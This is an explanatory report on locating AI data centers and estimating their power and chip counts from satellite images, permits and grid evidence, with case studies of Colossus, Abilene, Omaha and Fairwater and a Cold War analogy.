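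Amazon's buildings are the most important exception. The company's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power, more than any other AI data center known to Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, it has no external cooling equipment, so an analyst who required all three features would have rejected it. The Madison County site was identified mainly by its resemblance to a known Amazon building. That method works very well for companies that reuse a design, but it doesn't help with an owner's first site.

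### Clymer's image classifier

People would take a very long time to look at every large building in a country, but software can be trained to do it. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a data center classifier in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The smallest was a small university cluster, according to a note in the data.

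The perfect score is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 MW. With 20 sites, the classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), but with 100 the limit would be 3%.

The evidence on small sites is even thinner. A classifier that could find half of them would still miss all four in a sample of four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size at which the classifier begins to fail could be anywhere in that range, or somewhat above it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

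A bigger gap is the missing false-positive rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the classifier mistook for data centers. A program that flagged every building with big cooling equipment could find nearly every large site and still be almost useless for a search.

The Federation of American Scientists, writing after Clymer's work, still calls automated detection "primarily conceptual". It argues that training a detector would take many images, and that data centers are hard to distinguish systematically from other industrial buildings. This is compatible with Clymer's result, because the sites in that sample had known power capacities, so somebody had already found them. Picking out such sites is much easier than searching a whole country, where nearly all buildings are not data centers.

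### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary buildings would raise 1,000 false alarms in a country with a million of them that are large. If the country has 100 large data centers and the detector finds them all, about 9% of the flagged buildings would be data centers. One hundred is a high number for most countries, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which they think is probably too low.

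An inspector looking for undeclared sites faces worse odds. If operators have declared 99 of the 100 data centers, the inspector can exclude those, which leaves one undeclared data center among 1,001 flagged buildings.

A government could cope with 1,000 false alarms. Sharp images of one square kilometer around each building would cost between $15,000 and several hundred thousand dollars in total. At ten minutes per image, one analyst could examine them all in about a month. If the analyst dismissed 95%, about 50 buildings would remain to investigate through permits, electricity records or a visit. More might remain, because the buildings that software misidentifies as data centers, such as cold stores with rows of fans, are also the ones a person is most likely to misidentify.

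These figures depend heavily on the error rate. A rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms, which would take the same analyst most of a year to check. Flagging every building with a cooling tower would be impractical, because it would pick out 430,000 of a million buildings if they had towers at the same rate as the largest American commercial buildings.

The work would shrink after the first survey. Searchers could keep a list of the buildings they had ruled out and run the detector mainly on new ones. If the country added 20,000 large buildings a year, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 20 false alarms a year. Searchers would still need to check existing buildings for new cooling equipment and substations. Musk's company put its first Colossus data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis, so a search for freshly cleared land would have missed it.

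### Watching a site go up

Searchers have many chances to notice a data center under construction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Even if construction takes only nine months, half of the shorter period, Sentinel-2 will pass over the site more than 50 times. Clouds will spoil some of those images, but at least one is likely to be clear before construction ends.

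Data-center construction usually proceeds in this order: clearing, layout, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning, when engineers test the systems and bring them into service. Clearing and roofs are visible even in images with 10-meter resolution.

The Federation of American Scientists followed most of these stages at a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the UAE. The developer, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. The federation used only free images, from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth.

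| Date | What the images show | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards and some white storage units | Nothing yet |
| October 14–15, 2024 | A site perimeter and a dark line, which a sharper image in November revealed as the start of a paved road | Ground broken; operation by the third quarter of 2025 |
| April 3, 2025 | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east | |
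| April 21, 2025 | | "Steel structures" complete; initial phase due in December 2026 |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark base layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | Thin metal framework, with foundations still exposed at the eastern end | |
| November 13, 2025 | A roof making significant progress | |

The images support Khazna's claim to have broken ground in October 2024 but contradict its April 2025 statement about the steel. The Federation of American Scientists bases the second conclusion mainly on the April 3 image, which shows incomplete foundations. However, that image was taken 18 days before the statement, and a fast builder could have done a lot in that time. The later images are more convincing because they show foundation work continuing in late May and June, and the metal framework only nearing completion in August.

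Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges. It could have meant steel that had been made but not yet erected. But most readers of the press release would have pictured a complete frame standing on the site, and the images rule that out.

They also made the original schedule look doubtful. Khazna had promised operation by September 2025 at the latest, but in April the foundations were still unfinished, so an investor could have anticipated the delay without paying for images. The initial phase is now due in December 2026, 26 months after the announcement, which is normal for the industry.

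Images from this period can show things that the roof later hides. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that analysts could use the foundations to estimate how many rows of racks a hall will hold, and from that its capacity. At Ajman, the opportunity lasted only a few months. Someone who finds a site after the roof is on can still use an older image, if a satellite happened to take a sharp one at the right time.

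Large campuses grow one building at a time, so a single image can show several stages. In one image of Amazon's Madison site, Epoch AI found finished roofs on buildings 6 and 7, a nearly finished roof on building 8 and a half-finished one on building 9. At Ridgeland, Epoch AI judged four buildings to be operational because their shells, backup generators and most of the landscaping looked complete. A fifth had a roof but lacked cooling equipment. Landscaping is a reasonable clue because contractors usually leave it until last, but it can't show whether the chips have arrived.

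Epoch AI found that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, and concluded that the phase would take longer than planned. Permits filed before a pause would still describe the old plan, so forecasting a site's opening requires recent images as well as documents.

### The computing still missing from the map

Epoch AI estimates what share of the world's AI computing it has found by comparing the capacity at the sites it has identified with the total implied by chip sales. The share was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, it had reached 46%, even though the total amount of AI computing was growing quickly.

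The database still lacks a large share of the world's AI chips. If the missing chips do as much computing per watt as the 15.1 gigawatts in the database, they need about 18 gigawatts, with a 90% interval of 4 to 35 gigawatts. The central estimate is equivalent to about 350 data centers of 50 MW each.

Much of this computing is probably missing because Epoch AI hasn't looked for it. The database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing. These smaller sites attract less news coverage, and some occupy ordinary commercial buildings.

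Coverage of China is probably incomplete too. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that displays Epoch AI's data, shows only three Chinese sites out of 86. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to a lack of Chinese data centers. Satellites can photograph China as easily as Ohio, but the local news stories and permits that analysts use to locate sites are harder to find.

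Sales records can show who owns chips even when nobody has located them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when Epoch AI's map covered only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI had separately traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to a company using data on chip owners. Most of the computing missing from the map therefore probably belongs to well-known companies and sits in ordinary data centers. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million chips to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. An inspector looking for undeclared sites should worry more about those million chips than about the 54% of computing that Epoch AI has yet to map.

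## Reading power lines, substations and generators

All the heat a data center sheds comes from the electricity supplied to it. Analysts can often use images to estimate the maximum power that its lines, transformers and generators can each deliver. Power lines can also help analysts find sites, since a new high-voltage line that ends where maps show no customer is worth investigating.

### Transmission lines

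In woodland, a new power line first appears as a long, straight strip of felled trees. A strip 45 meters wide spans four or five pixels of a free Sentinel-2 image, which is enough to follow it. On farmland and in deserts, crews have little to clear, so an analyst looks for patches of bare soil a few hundred meters apart, linked by vehicle tracks. Each patch surrounds a tower's foundations. A lattice tower has four concrete footings in a square, which are visible only in high-resolution commercial images.

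A finished tower is hard to make out from directly overhead, but its shadow shows its shape. The shadow also gives its height on level ground:

h = s × tan θ

Here s is the length of the shadow and θ is the sun's angle above the horizon. A tower that casts a 60-meter shadow when the sun is at 40° is about 50 meters tall.

Tower height is a clue to voltage. Higher voltages need more space between the conductors (the wires) and between the conductors and the ground or nearby trees, so the towers are taller and wider and the corridor is wider. Most lines carry alternating current in three phases, so three conductors make one circuit and a tower carrying six usually has two circuits. Above about 300 kilovolts (kV), builders hang a bundle of two or more conductors side by side for each phase, partly to reduce electrical discharge into the air. The conductors in a bundle are about 3 cm thick and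 less than half a meter apart, so counting them usually takes a drone or a low-flying aircraft.

These are rough figures for common American voltages. The capacities assume a short line, up to about 50 km.

| Voltage | Conductors per phase | Corridor width | Capacity of one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115–138 kV | 1 | 25–30 m | 200–240 MW |
| 230 kV | 1 or 2 | 30–45 m | 400–800 MW |
| 345 kV | 2 | About 45 m | 1,200 MW |
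| 500 kV | 3 | 50–60 m | 2,600 MW |
| 765 kV | 4 to 6 | About 60 m | 5,300 MW or more |

The capacities come from the formula for power in a three-phase circuit:

P = √3 × V × I

V is the voltage between phases and I is the current in each phase, assumed here to be 1,000 amperes per conductor. Heat limits the current, because a conductor that carries too much gets hot and sags. On long lines, voltage drop and stability impose a lower limit, so a 345 kV line 500 km long can carry only about 400 MW.

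A line's capacity is an upper limit on the power it delivers, and is often well above the actual amount. For example, a utility might serve a campus that needs at most 300 MW with two 230 kV circuits of 400 MW each, so that either can supply the whole site if the other fails. Together the circuits could carry 800 MW, but the campus would never draw more than 300 MW, and would average 180 to 240 MW if it ran at the 60–80% of maximum load typical of AI data centers. Utilities also build for future growth, and a line that passes a data center may be carrying power to other customers.

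### Substations

A substation lowers the voltage for use on the site, and its capacity sets a second, usually tighter limit on how much power the site can draw. Its transformers are the best guide to that capacity. Each looks like a large box with radiators along its sides, often between walls that keep a fire from spreading. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a switchyard, which redirects power without changing its voltage, generally has no visible transformers.

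A substation bay is a strip of equipment that connects one line or transformer to the busbars, the metal conductors that link the whole yard. The number of high-voltage bays shows how many circuits come in, and an empty bay suggests the owner plans to expand. Feeders carry the lower-voltage power out to the data halls, often underground.

Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data center are nearly the same as megawatts. A yard with four 60 MVA transformers can deliver about 240 MW, or 180 MW if the utility keeps one as a spare. The rating isn't visible from above, so an analyst has to estimate it by comparing the transformer with similar ones of known rating. The estimate can still be wrong, because fans and oil pumps can raise the rating of the same transformer by about two-thirds.

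Indoor substations, which are common in China and the Gulf, hide most of this. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some are indoors to reduce noise, or because they use gas-insulated switchgear. This switchgear encloses the high-voltage parts in sealed, gas-filled metal and takes up far less space than an open-air yard, so an analyst who judged its capacity by floor area would guess much too low. An analyst can do better by following the line to the last tower outside the building, then estimating the voltage and counting the circuits there. If the last stretch is underground, that tower may be some distance away.

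Analysts can estimate a substation's capacity by comparing its size with that of a substation whose capacity is known, as the Federation of American Scientists did for the first Colossus data center in Memphis. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image marked with an existing 8 MW substation northeast of the building and a future 150 MW substation to the northwest. An image from October 2025 shows a third yard to the southeast, about as large as the northwestern one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

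The utility's own figures are consistent with the capacities of the three yards, which add up to 308 MW. In May 2025 the utility said that the site was receiving 150 MW, with 142 MW coming through the northwestern substation and 8 MW through the old one. The site's owner, xAI, had asked for another 150 MW, and a new substation was under construction to supply it, which would bring the total to 300 MW. The total from the yards is much more precise than the range of 200–500 MW estimated from the site's cooling equipment.

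This is weak evidence for the method in general, though. The two large yards serve the same customer on the same grid, so they were likely to have similar equipment. The utility had also announced the third yard's purpose five months before the image was taken, so the test was not blind. The 150 MW figure is the utility's planned supply, not a measured load.

Colossus also shows that a grid connection can understate a data center's power use. The data center opened in June 2024, when the 150 MW substation was still only planned. An analyst who looked only at the grid connection would have seen 8 MW, enough for fewer than 8,000 H100-equivalents. xAI brought in gas turbines to power the rest.

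### Turbines and backup generators

Gas turbines that supply a site's main power look different from backup diesel generators. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the turbines at Colossus have cylindrical exhaust stacks, which look circular from above, and square gray air filters beside them. The turbines are arranged in rows and face the same way. The backup generators are smaller, pale boxes that look like shipping containers.

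Counting backup generators can give a good estimate of a site's peak power, because operators often install enough to run the whole site. Sixty 2.5 MW generators would suggest a peak of 150 MW. Air quality permits usually list the number of generators and their ratings. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites. An operator might decide, for example, that a training run can stop during a blackout. Generator capacity is therefore more reliable as a lower bound on a site's peak power than as an upper bound.

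Combining several kinds of evidence helps in estimating a data center's power. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, based on sources including the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

In March 2025, a chartered plane photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center. Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines* reports that this was far more than the company had sought permits for. But the photographs didn't show how many were running, and local officials said only 15 were.

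According to the NAACP, the thermal images from April showed nearly all of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat, which meant they were running. A running turbine is much easier to spot in thermal images than a running chiller, because its exhaust, at around 500 °C, heats the metal stack. The images could not show how much power each turbine was producing.

Accounts of the permits differ. The Federation of American Scientists says xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which obtained the images, says the company installed all 35 turbines without any permits. The second account fits better with the county's position at the time, which was that xAI did not need any.

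A satellite image from October 19, 2025, showed only 12 turbines, three months after the county permitted 15. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the removals to public complaints. That is plausible, but the company may also have needed fewer turbines because the utility had expected to deliver the second 150 MW that fall.

Meanwhile, xAI had started again in Southaven, Mississippi, where it installed 27 turbines to power Colossus 2. The turbines ran while still on the trailers that delivered them, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* puts their combined capacity at up to 495 MW, or about 18 MW each, and says xAI had no permits when it installed or ran them. Thermal footage in Floodlight's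 *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* shows some of them running in late January 2026.

The NAACP sued xAI on April 14, 2026. The US Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed on constitutional grounds, but Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, according to Jones (2026) in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*. She rejected xAI's own request for dismissal on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. She has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law. The images showed what equipment was on site and what was hot, but the court had to decide whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit.

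### Supplies that are hard to see

A small site doesn't need a transmission line. A data center that draws 12 MW needs a current of about 200 amperes at 34.5 kV, a common voltage for local distribution. One circuit on ordinary poles or one cable in a trench can carry this. The trench shows as a strip of disturbed soil until plants grow back.

Utilities can also bury high-voltage cables, but this typically costs several times as much as an overhead line, so long buried routes are uncommon outside cities. A government determined to hide a large site might accept the cost, or bury only the last kilometer or two so that the visible line appeared to serve something else.

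Reusing an old connection costs even less. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories already draw tens or hundreds of megawatts around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and some have as much as 500 MW. If a mine's owner replaced the mining machines with AI chips, the lines and substation could stay as they were, and new cooling equipment might be the only visible change.

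A site with its own power plant may have no grid connection. The plant is hard to hide because it has stacks and gives off a lot of heat, but it doesn't have to be next to the data center. In the Southaven case, an analyst who examined only the land around the data center would have missed up to 495 MW of generating capacity in the next state. A buried gas pipeline leaves as little trace as a buried cable, so the fuel supply may not reveal the plant's location either.

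### Estimating the power of Soviet nuclear plants

American intelligence analysts faced much the same problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to know how much enriched uranium and plutonium the Soviet Union was making. The main enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of electricity. For a given design, output rises in proportion to power, so analysts could estimate a plant's output from an estimate of its power use.

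The best-documented attempt relied mainly on a picture in a magazine, though it also used photographs of transmission lines. *The Decryption of a Picture*, by the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves, a former power controller from Boston, came across the picture in August 1958. It showed the control room for the Urals electricity grid, with a diagram of the network across one wall. Soviet censors had taped over the names and meters.

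Reeves identified the power stations from the layout of their lines and the number of their generators. For example, a British delegation had seen five generators at one station and eight at another, which matched the symbols on the wall. He then filled in the network using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

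Images from camera balloons that had drifted across the Soviet Union supplied some of the missing information. In one image, Reeves judged from the width of a forest cut that it probably held two 110 kV lines. Another showed that the 220 kV route from a large power station bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil, so the station's output had to be going to two nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk.

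Reeves concluded that seven 110 kV lines and three 220 kV lines served the plant. At 1,000 amperes per conductor, these could have carried nearly 2,500 MW. Older, thinner conductors might have carried only half that, about 1,240 MW. He got a lower figure by working out how the output of the known power stations would divide among the lines. He finished in April 1959, and in July a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three nuclear sites.

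| Site | Reeves's estimate | What the U-2 photographs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh-Neyvinsk, uranium enrichment | 1,000 MW ± 15% | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym, plutonium production | 150 MW ± 30% | Nothing, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura, then unidentified | Up to 100 MW | Substations arranged as he had predicted |

An error of 10% is remarkably small for work based on a censored photograph. However, the figure used to check it was also estimated from photographs, since nobody had a meter reading from the plant. Gaseous diffusion plants run steadily, so their power supply is a better guide to their consumption than it is for a data center.

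Analysts learned less from photographs alone. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) combined satellite and aircraft images to trace the same grid two years later. Its analysts found what were probably two 110 kV lines entering a cloud-covered area near the town of Arti, where maps showed no industry that would need them. They suspected an undisclosed use but could not see one. They also searched farther east for new factories that might explain the region's large power supply, and found none in the cloud-free areas. They used Soviet circuit diagrams to help judge the voltage of some lines, and the report corrected one label from 400 or 500 kV to 220 kV.

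Even an accurate estimate of a plant's power did not show how much the plant produced. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, writes that by 1965 US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering the diffusion plants. Its estimates of their output were still very uncertain because it didn't know how efficient the plants were. It also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges, which need far less electricity to do the same work. In 1964 it judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely. That same year the Soviets finished a full-scale centrifuge plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site whose power supply Reeves had estimated so well. The owner of a data center could similarly replace H100s with newer chips and more than double its computing capacity without adding a transformer.

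## Estimating power from cooling equipment

Like a substation, cooling equipment limits how much power a site can use, because it has to remove the heat the computers produce. An analyst can therefore estimate the computers' power from the fans outside. Epoch AI has published a method for doing this. Its estimates have come close to figures that companies disclosed, but it once overestimated a Microsoft building's power by a factor of about four.

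### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling, because a cooling tower can shed several times as much heat as a dry cooler with the same fans. It then counts the units and the fans on each, and measures each fan's diameter and each unit's floor area. In an image with 30 cm pixels, a tower fan 5.5 meters wide spans about 18 pixels, so misjudging its width by one pixel changes its calculated area by about 11%. Chiller fans are usually less than a meter wide and span about three pixels, so an analyst can count them but not measure them well.

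The next step is to convert these features into a cooling capacity. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used regression, which finds the curve that best fits a set of data, to relate their capacity to their visible features. For air-cooled chillers, the curve gives capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate curve. Two formulas then give the power:

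IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment has to remove along with the heat from the computers. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4 by default, depending on the owner, unless it has good evidence for another value. Choosing the wrong default changes the estimate of total facility power by about a sixth.

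Researchers had already used similar methods on cities. *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* (2023) describes software that finds chillers in aerial images and estimates their capacity. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Using AI to Measure Cooling Demand from Aerial Imagery* reports a later study that put Manhattan's installed cooling capacity at about 10.6 gigawatts and its annual cooling demand at ten terawatt-hours. The equipment could meet that demand by running at full output for only about 940 hours a year. Data centers use their cooling far more steadily than offices do, but the method still estimates the most heat their equipment can remove, not how much it is removing.

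### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. Epoch AI's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document provides a check. It gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute is one "cooling tower ton", which equals 4,396 watts:

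144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. However, the permit gives only a flow of water, and converting it to heat requires assuming that the water cools by 5.6 °C (10 °F) in the tower. If it cooled by half as much, the same flow would carry away half the heat. The permit therefore confirms Epoch AI's estimate of the towers' size, but it does not confirm that the building produces 210 MW of heat.

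With a cooling overhead of 1.1, plausible for a Google site, 210.5 MW of cooling would support about 191 MW of IT power. Multiplying that by 1.2 gives about 230 MW for the whole building. But Epoch AI's September 2026 entry for the site lists only 79 MW of IT power per building.

Some of the gap may be heat from the chillers' compressors. A cooling tower ton is 25% larger than an ordinary ton of refrigeration because the tower has to shed that heat too. Excluding compressor heat, the towers could handle about 168 MW from the building. If one of the seven is a spare, the figure falls to 144 MW, which is still nearly twice 79 MW. Google may also have chosen a smaller temperature drop, or left room for more equipment. Part of the building could hold ordinary servers, which Epoch AI leaves out of its computing totals. An overhead image can't show which explanation is right. If 79 MW is correct,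 an estimate from the towers alone would be about 2.4 times too high.

### From megawatts to chips

To estimate how many AI chips a site holds, Epoch AI divides its IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server as the chip. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead of 1.74, which it derived from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips.

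Each building at the Stargate site in Abilene has 103 MW of IT power. A chip in a GB200 rack can use up to 1,200 watts, or about 2.09 kW after multiplying by 1.74, so each building could hold about 49,000 chips. Each chip does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so a building would have about 125,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 139 MW of IT power for 100,000 H100s, or 1.39 kW each. At that rate, an Abilene building filled with H100s would hold only about 74,000.

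Epoch AI rarely identifies a data center's chips from images. It usually infers them from estimates of which chips each company owns, and assumes that chips start work about three months after their sale. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Some of the ownership estimates come from Epoch AI's analysis of data centers, which could make the inference circular. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only the estimates that have an independent basis.

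In Omaha, Epoch AI assigns all five existing and planned buildings the same IT power but very different amounts of computing:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 2.0 kW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 0.7 kW |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 0.26 kW |
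| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 0.20 kW |

Building 5 would do ten times as much computing as Building 1 with the same power. The forecasts could be wrong, since Google has not started either of the last two buildings. But Building 3 already has nearly three times the estimated computing of Building 1. At this site, not knowing which chips a building uses could cause a larger error in estimating its computing than misjudging its power.

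### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. For other sites, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips.

That range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A model tuned to fit one set of sites will usually do worse on new ones.

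Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW. Product specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, although Epoch AI hasn't seen any that large. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fewer than one estimate in a hundred would be off by more than a factor of two. This applies only when the analyst has identified the equipment correctly.

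The range is wide partly because the same machine can remove different amounts of heat in different conditions. A dry cooler's capacity is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the liquid entering it and the outside air. With air at 25 °C, a cooler can remove about twice as much heat from liquid at 45 °C as from liquid at 35 °C. As operators move to warmer coolant, a model based on today's typical specifications could underestimate the power of new sites.

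Colossus 2 in Memphis provided a good test of the method. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 air-cooled chillers there on August 22, 2025, and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 in an image from September 8 and also estimated 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW per chiller.

SpaceX, which now owns the site, later reported in an investor filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. By that figure, the estimate from the chillers was about 16% too low, which is a good result for a method based on counting equipment in an image. However, Elon Musk had also been posting about the site, so the analysts may already have had some idea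 of its power.

A rough estimate can be enough to disprove a large claim. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware) reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Even if the true figure had been twice that, the site would have had only 700 MW. Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power at the time and reached 946 MW in June.

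For the June figure, Epoch AI again relied on SpaceX's filing, which described an expansion to at least 830 MW of server power. The cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW of IT power, and the power supply suggested about 900 MW. Both estimates are close to 946 MW, but this test is weaker than the first because Epoch AI knew which figure it was trying to confirm.

### When the equipment misleads

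The method's worst known error occurred at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook the large fans beside a building for cooling towers, and its model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans were part of air-cooled condensers, which blow outside air over sealed coils and don't evaporate water.

Dry cooling equipment is easy to mistake for cooling towers because fan size alone can't separate the two. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* says that Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) wide. They are larger than the fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha. Documents can be more helpful than fan size. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* says that more than 90% of the facility will use a closed loop of liquid that is filled once and recirculated.

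The physics of dry coils and cooling towers explains most of the error. Air that warms by 10 °C as it passes over a dry coil carries away about 12 kilojoules of heat per cubic meter. In a cooling tower, for example, air that enters at 25 °C and 50% humidity and leaves saturated at 30 °C carries away nearly 60 kilojoules per cubic meter, mostly in the water vapor. Mistaking dry coils for a cooling tower could therefore produce an estimate about five times too high. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the 1.5 GW. Unlike the entries for Omaha and Abilene, this one does not list the cooling model as a basis for its figures.

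Epoch AI's public forecasts for Fairwater have fallen too. *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts for four buildings, but warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. The current projection is 2.263 gigawatts of IT power across 11 buildings. Microsoft has changed the site's design since then, so not all of the reduction is a correction.

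Epoch AI noticed this mistake because the result was absurd. The same mistake at a smaller site could raise the estimate from 25 MW to 100 MW, which would be easier to believe if the building was large.

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. The model therefore can't estimate the power of New Carlisle, which accounts for about 7% of the IT power in Epoch AI's database. For such sites, analysts have to rely on other evidence, such as permits for backup generators. Epoch AI notes that the plans for one data center in the Amazon project that serves Anthropic include 238 emergency diesel generators.

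Spare units can also inflate an estimate. Operators usually install more cooling than they need so that they can repair a unit without shutting down computers. If one of seven cooling towers is a spare, counting all seven would raise the estimate by about 17%. The effect can be much larger at a small site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe air-cooled chillers with capacities of a few hundred tons each, so each can cool roughly 1 MW. A 1 MW site with one working chiller and one spare would look like a 2 MW site.

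Satellite images of the first Colossus site in Memphis showed extra cooling equipment because the owner was replacing one cooling system with another. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image from October 19, 2025, and called the site unique for having both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. It reports that Epoch AI calculated a capacity of about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published 300 MW.

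Epoch AI's timeline for the site shows that the mixture was temporary. By September 2025 workers had removed some of the chillers and were adding large cooling towers. By February 2026 they had disconnected or removed all the chillers. Anyone who added up all the equipment in the October image would have counted both the old cooling system and its replacement. Analysts can avoid this by comparing images from several dates.

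The range of 200 to 500 MW includes the right answer but is too wide to be very useful. The number of chips gives a better estimate. Musk's company reported 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which Epoch AI converts to 278 MW of IT power. Another 30,000 B200s bring the total to 340 MW. Anthropic, which rents the whole site, said in May 2026 that it had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, which is roughly consistent with these figures.

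### Checking the answer at Abilene

Any one method can go wrong, so Epoch AI compares several where it can. For Abilene, it had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. It chose 147 MW, below the midpoint of about 165 MW, because it gave some sources more weight than others. Eight buildings at 147 MW each would need 1,176 MW, which is consistent with the 1.2 GW that the developer, Crusoe, planned for the campus.

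Later evidence supports the choice. Crusoe had reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which implies a peak PUE of about 1.43 if each building's total power is 147 MW. On September 10, 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. Epoch AI points out that this is also 103 MW per building. Oracle and Crusoe are partners on the project, so their figures may not be independent, but Oracle's statement confirms that the completed buildings have the capacity Crusoe had planned.

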